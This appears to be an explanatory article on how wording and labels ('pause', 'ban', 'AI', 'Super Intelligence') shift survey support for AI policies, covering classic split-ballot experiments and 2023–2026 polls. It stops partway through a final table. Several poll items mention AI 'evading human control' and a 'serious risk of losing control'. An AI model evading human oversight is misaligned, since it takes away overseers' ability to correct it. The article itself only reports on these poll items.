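# How contested labels shape public and expert opinion on AI policy

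## How can a word change an opinion about a policy?

Governments, companies and campaign groups disagree about how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and all of them appeal to public opinion. Their evidence comes mostly from surveys that describe a policy in a sentence or two and ask people whether they support it. If one pollster calls a halt to the training of powerful AI models a "pause" and another calls the same halt a "moratorium", they may get different results. Survey researchers have studied such differences since the 1940s, mostly on older subjects such as free speech and poverty. Some of the wordings they compared made no difference, but one famous pair produced results more than forty percentage points apart.

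### Labels and frames

A label is a word or short phrase that people use to name a policy, system or group. "Licensing", for example, is a label for a rule that requires an authority's permission before anyone begins an activity. In AI policy, that activity is usually training or releasing a very capable model. A label is contested when parties with a stake in the outcome dispute its meaning or proper use. For example, some companies call any model "open source" if the public can download its trained parameters, while critics reserve the term for models that come with more, such as the code and a free licence.

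Choosing a label is one form of framing, a term that Druckman (2001) observed typically escapes precise and consistent definition. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes two kinds. Equivalence framing describes the same content in different words, such as saying that an AI model answers 95% of medical questions correctly or that it gets 5% of them wrong. Emphasis framing draws attention to different aspects or consequences of a thing, which changes the content too. For example, one speaker may present the licensing of AI developers as protection against accidents, and another as an expense that only the largest companies can afford. A 2018 review by Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in ten of the frames in political communication experiments were emphasis frames. Most reported "framing effects" are therefore a poor guide to how much a single word can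 change an opinion.

Policy labels rarely fit either category neatly. A pause is temporary, while a ban may be permanent, so a poll that swaps one word for the other also changes the policy. Even strictly equivalent phrases can carry different information. Brugman notes that a speaker may hint at their own view of a plan by reporting either that two-thirds of voters back it or that a third oppose it. Listeners who respond to the hint are using real information about the speaker, though not about the plan.

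### Essentially contested concepts

Agreeing on a definition would end some disputes over words, but the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people cannot reach such agreement for certain concepts. He imagined a sport like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters have respectable reasons for calling their side the true champions, but no principle determines whether speed or direction matters more.

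Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must express approval of some achievement; the achievement must have several parts; people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity; and the concept must be open to unpredictable change. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept, and must understand something of their criteria. The last two conditions distinguish such a concept from a confused one. Everyone must trace their use to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. Democracy was one of his cases. Some people take it to mean chiefly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, others equal access to office, and others the continuous participation of citizens, but all of them trace their use to a long tradition of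 revolt against inequality. Gallie admitted that none of his real cases met every condition exactly, and he wondered whether rivalry over "democracy" did more to increase conflict than to improve anything.

A tactical dispute over a word lacks this common ground. It resembles the case Gallie wanted to exclude, in which a slogan "serves simply to confuse two different concepts". In AI debates, "moratorium" can mean either a suspension of AI development or a suspension of state laws on AI. People who want one may well oppose the other, but they agree on what a moratorium is, and adding a few words ("on state laws") removes the confusion. "Safety" is a harder case, because it expresses approval and covers several things that sincere people can rank differently. It is less clear that everyone who uses it in AI debates looks back to a common exemplar.

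Motive is not a reliable way to sort the cases, because a group can sincerely believe that a word means one thing and also promote that meaning because it helps to win a vote. In Gallie's example of a sport, a team wins over wavering spectators partly by how loudly its supporters applaud.

### Two classic experiments

Researchers can isolate the effect of a word with a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. Comparing two polls from different firms can't separate out the effect of wording, because the samples, dates and preceding questions differ too.

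Donald Rugg published the best-known example in 1941. A random half of an American sample was asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. *Forbid Or Allow?*, by the CBS News pollster Frankovic, reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, a 21-point gap even though the two answers seem to have the same legal outcome.

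The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" does not always reappear. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 34% of respondents would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow one. Yet in the same year's survey, Frankovic reports, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) report in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that replications vary in the size and even the direction of the effect, but that a meta-analysis by Holleman found a large average effect in the same direction as Rugg's.

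Rugg's explanation for the 21-point gap, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, focused on indifferent respondents. Their four experiments, with 1,008 German adults, supported the idea that these people say no to both questions because they want neither to ban something nor to give permission for it. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concluded that people translate similar attitudes into different answers depending on the verb, so neither question is more valid. If so, the gap reflects how people use "yes" and "no" with each verb, rather than a change in their opinion of the speeches.

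The choice between "forbid" and "allow" may also affect how much people change their minds when they read arguments about a policy. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments with 655 participants on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecues in public places. After reading arguments on both sides, participants who considered whether to forbid something changed their initial attitudes more than those who considered whether to allow it.

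The effect also occurs with words other than those two verbs. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, altered 16 of the 30 statements on a website that helped voters in the Dutch city of Utrecht compare their views with those of the parties. For example, some users saw a statement that the most polluting cars should be "allowed in" the city centre, while others saw one that they should be "banned from" it. The 31,112 users presumably wanted good advice and had reason to answer carefully, but negative wordings still led to answers more favourable to whatever the statement was about. The effect appeared mainly among users with less education and less interest in politics.

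The other classic result comes from the General Social Survey, which asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various items. Since 1984, it has given random groups of respondents different names for the same items. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports that in 1985, 19.3% of those asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 64.7% of those asked about "assistance to the poor". *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) finds that the gap averaged 43.7 points over fifteen surveys and stayed between 38 and 47 points in every survey year.

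The same surveys varied ten other items, and those results deserve as much attention as the famous one. The table shows some of them, and each row is based on about 29,300 respondents.

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | "Too little" under the standard wording, compared with the alternative (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
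| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

The last two differences are indistinguishable from zero, even in a sample this large. Most of the phrases that gained support described a result, such as a solved problem or a falling crime rate, while the alternatives named only an area of spending. Nobody could have predicted the size of the welfare gap from the results for defence, and a finding about one AI label is no better for predicting the effect of another.

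### Five routes from a word to an answer

A word can change an opinion about a policy through the associations it brings to mind. In a 1987 paper, Smith examined which associations lowered support for "welfare". An earlier researcher had called the word a code for racism, but in the 1984 and 1985 surveys, racial attitudes were no more closely related to answers about "welfare" than to answers about "assistance to the poor". Smith suggested that people associated "welfare" with waste and bureaucracy instead. In 1984, people who opposed more spending on welfare tended to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor did not. The evidence for this explanation is thin because the surveys had no direct question about waste, and the link between welfare and taxes did not appear in 1985. The surveys also don't rule out race, since an unflattering racial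 image could lower support among tolerant and intolerant people alike.

Respondents also guess a policy's provisions from its name, because few have a bill in front of them. "Welfare" may suggest cash payments, and "assistance to the poor" food or housing. If so, the groups asked about each term judged different programmes, and both may have answered accurately. "Licensing" of AI could likewise bring to mind a driving test or the permit for a nuclear plant. Actual differences in content can change opinion substantially. In a 1968 Gallup poll that Smith cites, 31.9% endorsed welfare payments of up to $3,200 for a family of four, while 77.2% wanted the government to guarantee enough work for a wage earner to make that sum.

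A more recent test suggests that "the poor" matters as much as "welfare" in the classic pair. In June 2024, YouGov asked half of 1,105 Americans about government "welfare" and the other half about government "assistance", and found no significant difference in their answers. But YouGov asked different questions from the classic test, such as who receives the money and whether particular groups get too much, so the result cannot show that "welfare" has lost its negative connotations.

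A label can also signal who supports a policy. If only one party says "guardrails", a voter who hears the word learns whose idea it probably is and can answer out of loyalty, without having a view of the policy itself. Politicians' names signal this more openly. When the polling company HarrisX tested descriptions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, some of its material mentioned Presidents Obama and Trump. Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022) conceded in *Putting Things in Context* that the names could have stirred feelings unrelated to the deal.

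Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Kamoen and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which respondents were, on most items, more likely to agree with a positive statement, such as that advertising leads to better products, than to disagree with its negative counterpart. Some of the agreement in a poll that asks people to agree or disagree with "the government should regulate AI" is probably acquiescence. But people don't always acquiesce. Acquiescence would have raised the "yes" answers to both questions in Rugg's experiment, and the result went the other way. Kamoen and colleagues also ran twelve experiments on how readers rate texts, and for five of thirteen word pairs, respondents were likewise more willing to reject the negative word than to endorse the positive one.

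The last way wording can change an opinion is through the alternative it presents. According to one older review, people tend to choose an option more often when it appears alone than when it appears beside a competitor. Kamoen and colleagues cite other research that found adding "or oppose" to a question makes little or no difference. These findings are compatible because "or oppose" adds nothing respondents didn't already know, whereas a fully stated rival position, like those in some polls on pausing AI, gives them a reason to leave the first option.

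### Pseudo-opinions

A word can change an opinion more easily by any of these five routes when the person has no settled view. A pseudo-opinion is an answer made up on the spot by someone who had no view before being asked. Respondents tend to give such answers on unfamiliar subjects because they want to be helpful or to finish, and have little to go on except the wording of the question.

Chung and colleagues measured how much a short description can change people's answers. They surveyed 12,053 American adults about four subjects that get little public attention, giving them either no background or a neutral, positive or negative description. Without background, between 33% and 50% answered "don't know". Support for the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, rose from 45% with no description to 69% with a neutral one. Even a negative description raised support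 to 60%, while opposition rose only from 9% to 11%. Averaged over the four subjects, negative descriptions added six percentage points to support and two to opposition. Plant-based meat was the exception, with opposition rising from 25% to 32% after a negative description. Some respondents may have learned enough from a few lines to form a real opinion, but the experiment can't distinguish them from people who guessed.

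Wording can easily change opinions about AI policy. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that many surveys assumed familiarity with AI instead of measuring it. They also point out that AI "is not just one thing." Surveys have used the term for chatbots, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Many more people have used AI since then, but using a chatbot doesn't teach them what a licensing regime would require.

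The evidence is mixed on whether wording affects only people with weak views, whom a pollster could set aside. Holleman and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that measures of attitude strength explain the forbid/allow gap about as often as they fail to, and that a few studies found larger effects among people with intense views. Offering a "don't know" option helps, but the wording may still change the answers of some people who decline it.

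### How large a difference has to be

Random assignment leaves the accidents of the draw, and the margin of error measures them. For the difference between two percentages from separate random groups, the 95% margin is

$$
1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}
$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, written as decimals, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each group.

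In an invented survey, 1,000 people are split into two groups of 500. In one group, 56% support a "pause" in AI development, and in the other, 49% support a "moratorium" with identical terms, a difference of 7 points. The variances of the two shares are 0.56 × 0.44 / 500 = 0.000493 and 0.49 × 0.51 / 500 = 0.000500. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, √0.000993 = 0.0315, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 6.2 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.8 to 13.2 points. The wording probably matters, but its effect could be trivial or very large.

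A press report of this survey would probably give a margin of about 3 points, which is correct for a single percentage from all 1,000 people. The margin on the difference between the two groups is twice that, because each group has half the people and both percentages have sampling error. Similarly, YouGov's test of "welfare" against "assistance" has a published margin of 3.5 points for the whole sample, but roughly 7 for a comparison of the halves. The test could easily have missed a 4-point effect, though not a 40-point one. Weighting, which pollsters use to make a sample resemble the population, usually widens the margin further. Even without weighting, a pollster would need about 4,300 respondents to reduce the margin on the difference to 3 points, and few polls on AI policy are that large.

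## Does it matter whether a system is called AI, an algorithm or superintelligence?

A survey question about a policy such as a "pause" or "licensing" also has to name the technology the policy would apply to. One newspaper may call software that ranks job applicants an algorithm while another calls it artificial intelligence. Since September 2026, American federal agencies have been instructed to call it "Super Intelligence". Researchers have tested several of the older names in experiments, but they mostly asked people for their impressions of a system and seldom asked what the government should do about it.

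### Ten names for a decision-making system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test, which consisted of two online experiments with native English speakers, most of them in the United Kingdom. In the first, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms that researchers had used for systems that make or support decisions: algorithm, automated system, artificial intelligence, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, technical system, robot and sophisticated statistical model. Participants learned nothing else about the system before rating how tangible, complex, controllable, familiar, human-like and competent it seemed, on scales from 1 to 5.

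The term affected all six ratings. It accounted for 44% of the variation between participants in familiarity and 36% in tangibility, but only 18% in competence, 14% in both controllability and human-likeness, and 11% in complexity. "Artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 for competence, compared with 3.74 for "algorithm" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". It also seemed the most human-like of the ten terms, though its average of 2.39 was below the middle of the scale. Participants thought it harder to control than a computer, a computer program or a robot.

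These effects are large partly because nobody told participants that the ten terms referred to the same system. Computers and machine learning are different things, so someone can reasonably find one more familiar than the other. The first experiment is therefore useful evidence of what people take each word to mean, but it doesn't test equivalence framing.

The differences disappeared when participants judged whether the system would be worse or better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. No term produced ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Average ratings differed by as much as 1.8 points between tasks. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

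### One decision under six names

The second experiment tested the words better because it kept the description of the system constant. Each of 622 participants read about a worker named Chris. In one scenario, his performance rating at a customer service centre depended on the content and tone of his recorded calls. In the other, a factory assigned him a machine component to check, based on records of past breakdowns. The decision came from a human manager or from a system with one of six names, chosen at random. Participants rated how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker, on scales from 1 to 7.

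| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Trust, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
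| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris, "artificial intelligence" scored lowest on fairness and trust, and "sophisticated statistical model" scored highest. The gap was about two-thirds of a standard deviation for fairness and almost a full one for trust, which is large for a change of name. Some of it may come from the positive connotations of "sophisticated". "Algorithm" also beat "artificial intelligence" on both measures, and "robot" beat it on trust, but these differences are not statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing five terms with a sixth. Each average came from only 40 to 48 people.

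The names mattered less when the system assigned work, and "sophisticated statistical model" ranked last among the machines instead of first. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who are uneasy about a machine doing a job may look harder for clues about it, and in a short scenario the name is one of the few clues they have. If so, names would matter most for the uses of AI that people argue about. More information, such as the system's accuracy, might weaken the effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

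A third measure, procedural justice, hardly changed with the system's name. It combined seven questions, including whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The task had a much larger effect than the name. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" 2.6 points fairer when it assigned work than when it evaluated Chris, two and a half times the largest gap between any two names.

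The scenarios came from an earlier study by Lee, which used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager who assigned work. In the new experiment, participants trusted the machine significantly less than the manager under four of the six names. Langer and colleagues concluded that the choice of word could determine whether a study supported Lee's result. But "algorithm" was one of those four names, so they did not reproduce the result even when they used Lee's word. Chance or some other difference between the studies must explain at least part of the discrepancy.

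### Other early evidence

In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot and colleagues (2020) collected words related to AI from 705 participants, then tested how such words affected anxiety about the technology in a second experiment with 552 participants. People viewed computers more positively than robots or "new technologies". Anxiety alone doesn't indicate a policy preference, since an anxious person might want strict regulation, more information or simply to avoid the technology.

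An American survey of 2,000 people, published in 2019, randomly assigned each respondent the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten applications used that technology. The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. On average, people asked about automation picked about one more application than people asked about AI, while those asked about robotics picked about half an application fewer. Some respondents asked about robotics didn't select the items with "robots" in their names, an error that was more common among people who seemed inattentive. A poll on regulating "automation" may therefore get answers about a wider range of machines than a poll on regulating "AI".

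These experiments all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Participants in the first Langer experiment rated their familiarity with "artificial intelligence" at 2.98 out of 5. That rating would probably be higher now, and familiarity could either weaken the effects of a name or give it new associations. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat later evidence from the AIMS survey, a series of nationally representative surveys of American adults. In 2023, respondents rated AI systems at 67 out of 100 for analytical thinking, while a separate sample rated "large language models", the type of AI behind ChatGPT, at 58. Respondents also attributed feelings to large language models slightly less than to AI in general. Since large language models are only one kind of AI, the two samples may have been judging different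 systems.

### AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence

Names for more advanced systems are harder to study because people disagree about what the systems would be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. "Human-level AI" suggests the same standard, and "superintelligence" suggests a higher one. "Superhuman AI" leaves open how many tasks the system must do better than people, since programs have been superhuman at chess for decades. "Powerful AI" has no threshold unless the speaker specifies one.

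Between May and July 2023, the AIMS survey asked 1,099 American adults how many years it would take for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence to arrive, but did not define the terms. Excluding people who answered "never", the median guesses were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others. Sentience Institute, the research organisation that ran the survey, said it gave no definitions because it wanted a baseline of how the public understood the terms.

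The organisation took the results to mean that the typical American expected AI to become general first and to reach human level and beyond soon afterwards. That is possible, but many respondents may never have heard of AGI and may have pictured something like the chatbots that had just become popular. The medians fit either explanation. They also can't be right or wrong as forecasts, because each respondent was putting a date on a different event.

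Another part of the survey suggests that many people were guessing. Respondents also estimated when AI would become sentient, a term the survey did define (as having the capacity for positive and negative experiences). That question had no "not sure" option, and 10% answered "never". On a separate question about whether AI could ever be sentient, 38% chose "not sure" and 24% said "never". The median estimate of five years until sentient AI is therefore based partly on answers from many people who would rather have said they didn't know.

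Defining labels helps only if the definitions are consistent with each other. In December 2023, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected AGI in August 2032, but on separate questions they expected "weak AGI" in October 2026 and superintelligence about two years after that. Sentience Institute noted that these forecasts put superintelligence four years before AGI. Each question defined its term, but the AGI question set a demanding test and the others used different ones. Questions that leave a label undefined can still show what people associate with it and, if the survey repeats them, how those associations change.

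*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic define superintelligence in a few different ways, though the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Guy Zidkia, the head of a smaller AI company, told Giella that it means surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A system could meet Zidkia's definition and still fall far short of what Wang described.

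### "Super Intelligence" as a government name for AI

In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described planned talks between the two governments about the risks of their most advanced models. President Trump had been complaining about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made this the policy of the executive branch.

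The new term replaced "AI" without narrowing its meaning. Giella reports that the order defines SI as whatever existing law defines as artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. It would include software that recommends films and systems like the one in the Langer scenario, which evaluates call centre workers.

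Official descriptions of older programmes also show that the words are interchangeable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described the Genesis Mission, a federal project to speed up scientific research, as an effort to use "artificial intelligence (AI)", but the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now calls it an "SI-for-Science initiative". The same website promotes "SI literacy" for schoolchildren, which presumably means teaching them about chatbots rather than hypothetical superintelligent systems. American statements about "SI" talks with China should likewise be read as statements about AI in general, unless they specify otherwise.

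The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, so the legal meaning could still change.

Use of the term is uneven. A State Department web page introduces an economic security programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". In a post Giella quotes, Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence. Hendrix notes that Elon Musk said he would rename his company SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and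 that Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call.

The word "superintelligence" is now seriously ambiguous in policy writing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning something far more capable than ordinary software. Under the executive order's definition, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would also cover film recommendations. Pollsters who ask about such a ban now have to explain which meaning they intend.

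Some respondents may also react to "SI" based on their view of Trump, who has called people "the enemy" if they still say "artificial intelligence". Others object to the term's associations. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argues that the usual vocabulary already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice. None of the early experiments included the new name, so they can't settle how it affects people. In the Langer experiments, participants thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more competent than "algorithm" but trusted it less to judge employees, so a grander name wouldn't necessarily make people more favourable.

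### From impressions to policy

Only a few of these studies asked what people wanted done about a technology. In the American survey published in 2019, randomly assigned groups were asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Average agreement was nearly the same for all three terms, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But about eight in ten respondents agreed, and few people would argue for careless management, so the choice of term could have had little effect on the answers. This is still the only randomised result here that comes close to measuring support for a policy.

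Support did differ when the name described a different kind of system. In the same survey, support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI. In the AIMS surveys, 27% supported legal rights for "robots/AIs", compared with 38% for "sentient robots/AIs". The AIMS figures come from separate samples, but the gap is larger than sampling error can explain. Respondents had good reason to answer differently, because they had read that a sentient system could suffer. Adding "sentient" had little effect on support for campaigns against exploiting AI, which was 53% without the word and 56% with it.

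The Langer results on fairness and trust could matter for policy, since people who think it unfair for AI to evaluate workers may want a law against it. But they may still think employers should decide for themselves, and Langer and colleagues didn't ask whether the call centre should be allowed to evaluate Chris that way.

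## How far does support for a pause or a ban depend on the wording?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI developers to "pause" training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Pollsters have since asked about pauses, bans and slowdowns, varying which systems would stop, for how long, and what would happen instead. Reported support for some kind of halt ranges from 21% to 82%, and both figures come from the same respondents in one survey.

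### The 2023 polls

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Support was 69% and opposition 13%, while 18% weren't sure. YouGov did not mention any disagreement with the letter, and respondents who knew little about AI may have deferred to the signatories.

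YouGov ran a second poll to check whether this had mattered. It split respondents into three groups. The first got no context, the second got the supporters' case, and the third got a short case from each side. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", at least among the versions it tested.

The strength of that conclusion depends on the size of the groups. If 1,000 people took part, a common number for a national poll, each group had about 333. The 95% margin of error for the difference between 58% and 61% would then be

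$$
1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{333}+\frac{0.61\times0.39}{333}}\approx 0.075
$$

or 7.5 points. The true effect of the supporters' case could have been anything from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 10.5. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the margin would have been 4.3 points, which is more than the difference itself. YouGov's result makes an effect as large as the one for "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" very unlikely, but it can't exclude one that would matter in a close vote.

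The two YouGov polls differed from each other by more than the three wordings did. After reading the supporters' case, 69% backed a pause in the first poll and 61% in the second. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain this difference, since the margin would be about 5 points even if the second group had only 333 people. The news may have changed between the polls, or different kinds of people may have answered. A reader who compared only the 69% with the 58% would have attributed the gap to wording, when most of it had another cause.

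YouGov used the word "pause" in all three versions and varied the arguments around it, which is emphasis framing. None of the polls in this section randomly assigned people to see the same policy called a "pause", a "moratorium" or a "ban", so the effect of the words themselves is still unknown.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults later in April 2023 and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and added a brief opposing view from other technology leaders. Rethink Priorities suggests that this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. Its respondents could also choose a neutral answer, and 20% did. The neutral option doesn't explain the whole gap, because among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause,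 compared with 74% in the YouGov group that read both cases. The two organisations also recruited respondents differently. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on an unfamiliar topic like this may produce pseudo-opinions.

Ipsos found much lower support at about the same time. In its poll, 44% of respondents wanted the government to temporarily ban the use of AI systems until they were better understood. "Ban" may sound harsher than "pause", but Ipsos was also asking about a much broader policy. Unlike a halt to some development, a ban on use would take away tools people already had.

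### One ban, two alternatives

The largest shift in support appears in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters. The institute designed and ran the survey itself on 10 and 11 June 2026, using panels of people who sign up to answer questions online. It has a stake in the results. In *New Polling*, it describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", and its sister organisation campaigns for a policy agenda. But it published the full wording of every question, which makes the survey unusually easy to check.

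Most of the policy questions were forced choices between two described approaches, with a "not sure" option. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and model producers would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The "ban", which other pollsters would probably call a pause, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

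| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. This is a contrast effect, in which people judge an option against the alternative they are offered. A label effect would require the same option to appear under different names, but the ban kept its name and, apart from a few words, its description. The drop could occur without anyone changing their mind about the ban, since a voter who likes guardrails best, the ban second and no regulation least would choose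 the ban over no regulation but guardrails over the ban.

Because the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 minus 21) must have chosen the ban in one but not the other. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists all 1,007 respondents under every pairing in the table, so the institute didn't assign the pairings at random, even though its description of the survey's methods mentions "split-sample experiments."

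When every respondent answers every question, earlier questions can influence later answers. In the published order, respondents chose between guardrails and no regulation before they first read about the ban. A few questions before that, they had judged a statement that there is a "serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI. These influences are unlikely to explain a 42-point drop, but they could have affected its size.

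Of the same respondents, 82% agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until the companies can demonstrate that they can control them. This is also a ban with an end condition, though it probably covers fewer systems than a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI. Respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement, a format that encourages people to agree regardless of content, and they didn't have to give up another policy to support it.

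The institute concluded that support for the ban over no regulation "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative". That is fair for most voters, but campaigners for a pause could object to how the institute described the guardrails. Models would have to include protections against extreme risks, including "evading human control", so a respondent could reasonably assume that the protections would work. A central disagreement between people who want a halt and people who want regulation without one is whether anyone knows how to build protections that work. The institute's own report cites the argument that keeping AI under human control is an unsolved problem. The 66% therefore shows that most voters prefer guardrails to a ban if the guardrails are effective, but they might choose differently if they doubted that the guardrails would work.

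The effect was similar but smaller for data centres. Support for banning new ones in the respondent's community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. The ban was described identically in both versions, but it was listed second without the guardrails and first with them. The fall was similar among Democrats (63% to 44%) and Republicans (49% to 29%).

The data-centre guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and retraining for workers. They did not cover the objections that the Miami Herald lists as common among opponents, such as noise and heavy use of water and electricity. It is odd that rules for AI models would make so many people accept a data centre nearby. Some may have objected to the AI industry more than to the building, and others may have taken "guardrails" as a sign that somebody was in charge.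 The institute interprets the result as showing that voters mainly oppose unregulated data centres. But 38% still wanted no data centres, and rules about AI would not help people who are worried about their water supply.

### What would stop, and until when

Most other recent polls didn't make people choose between a halt and a rival policy. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. Verasight told them that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on developing AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. As in the first YouGov poll, respondents heard who supported the idea but not who opposed it.

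The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults that autumn. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full account by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that respondents read long descriptions of both kinds of AI and rated lists of benefits, such as curing diseases, and risks, such as human extinction. Their answers are therefore better informed than most, but they come from people who had just spent several minutes thinking about the subject.

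Bryson Gillette asked people to rate each approach separately, so they could support more than one. A pause got 64% support and "slow, heavily regulated" development got 73%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. Many of them presumably wanted caution in general and approved of any cautious policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, similar respondents had to pick one approach, and most picked regulation.

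| Pollster and date | What would stop | When it could resume | Rival policy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Some kinds of AI development | After six months | None | 69% |
| Verasight, August 2025 | AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | When stronger regulations are in place | None | 67% |
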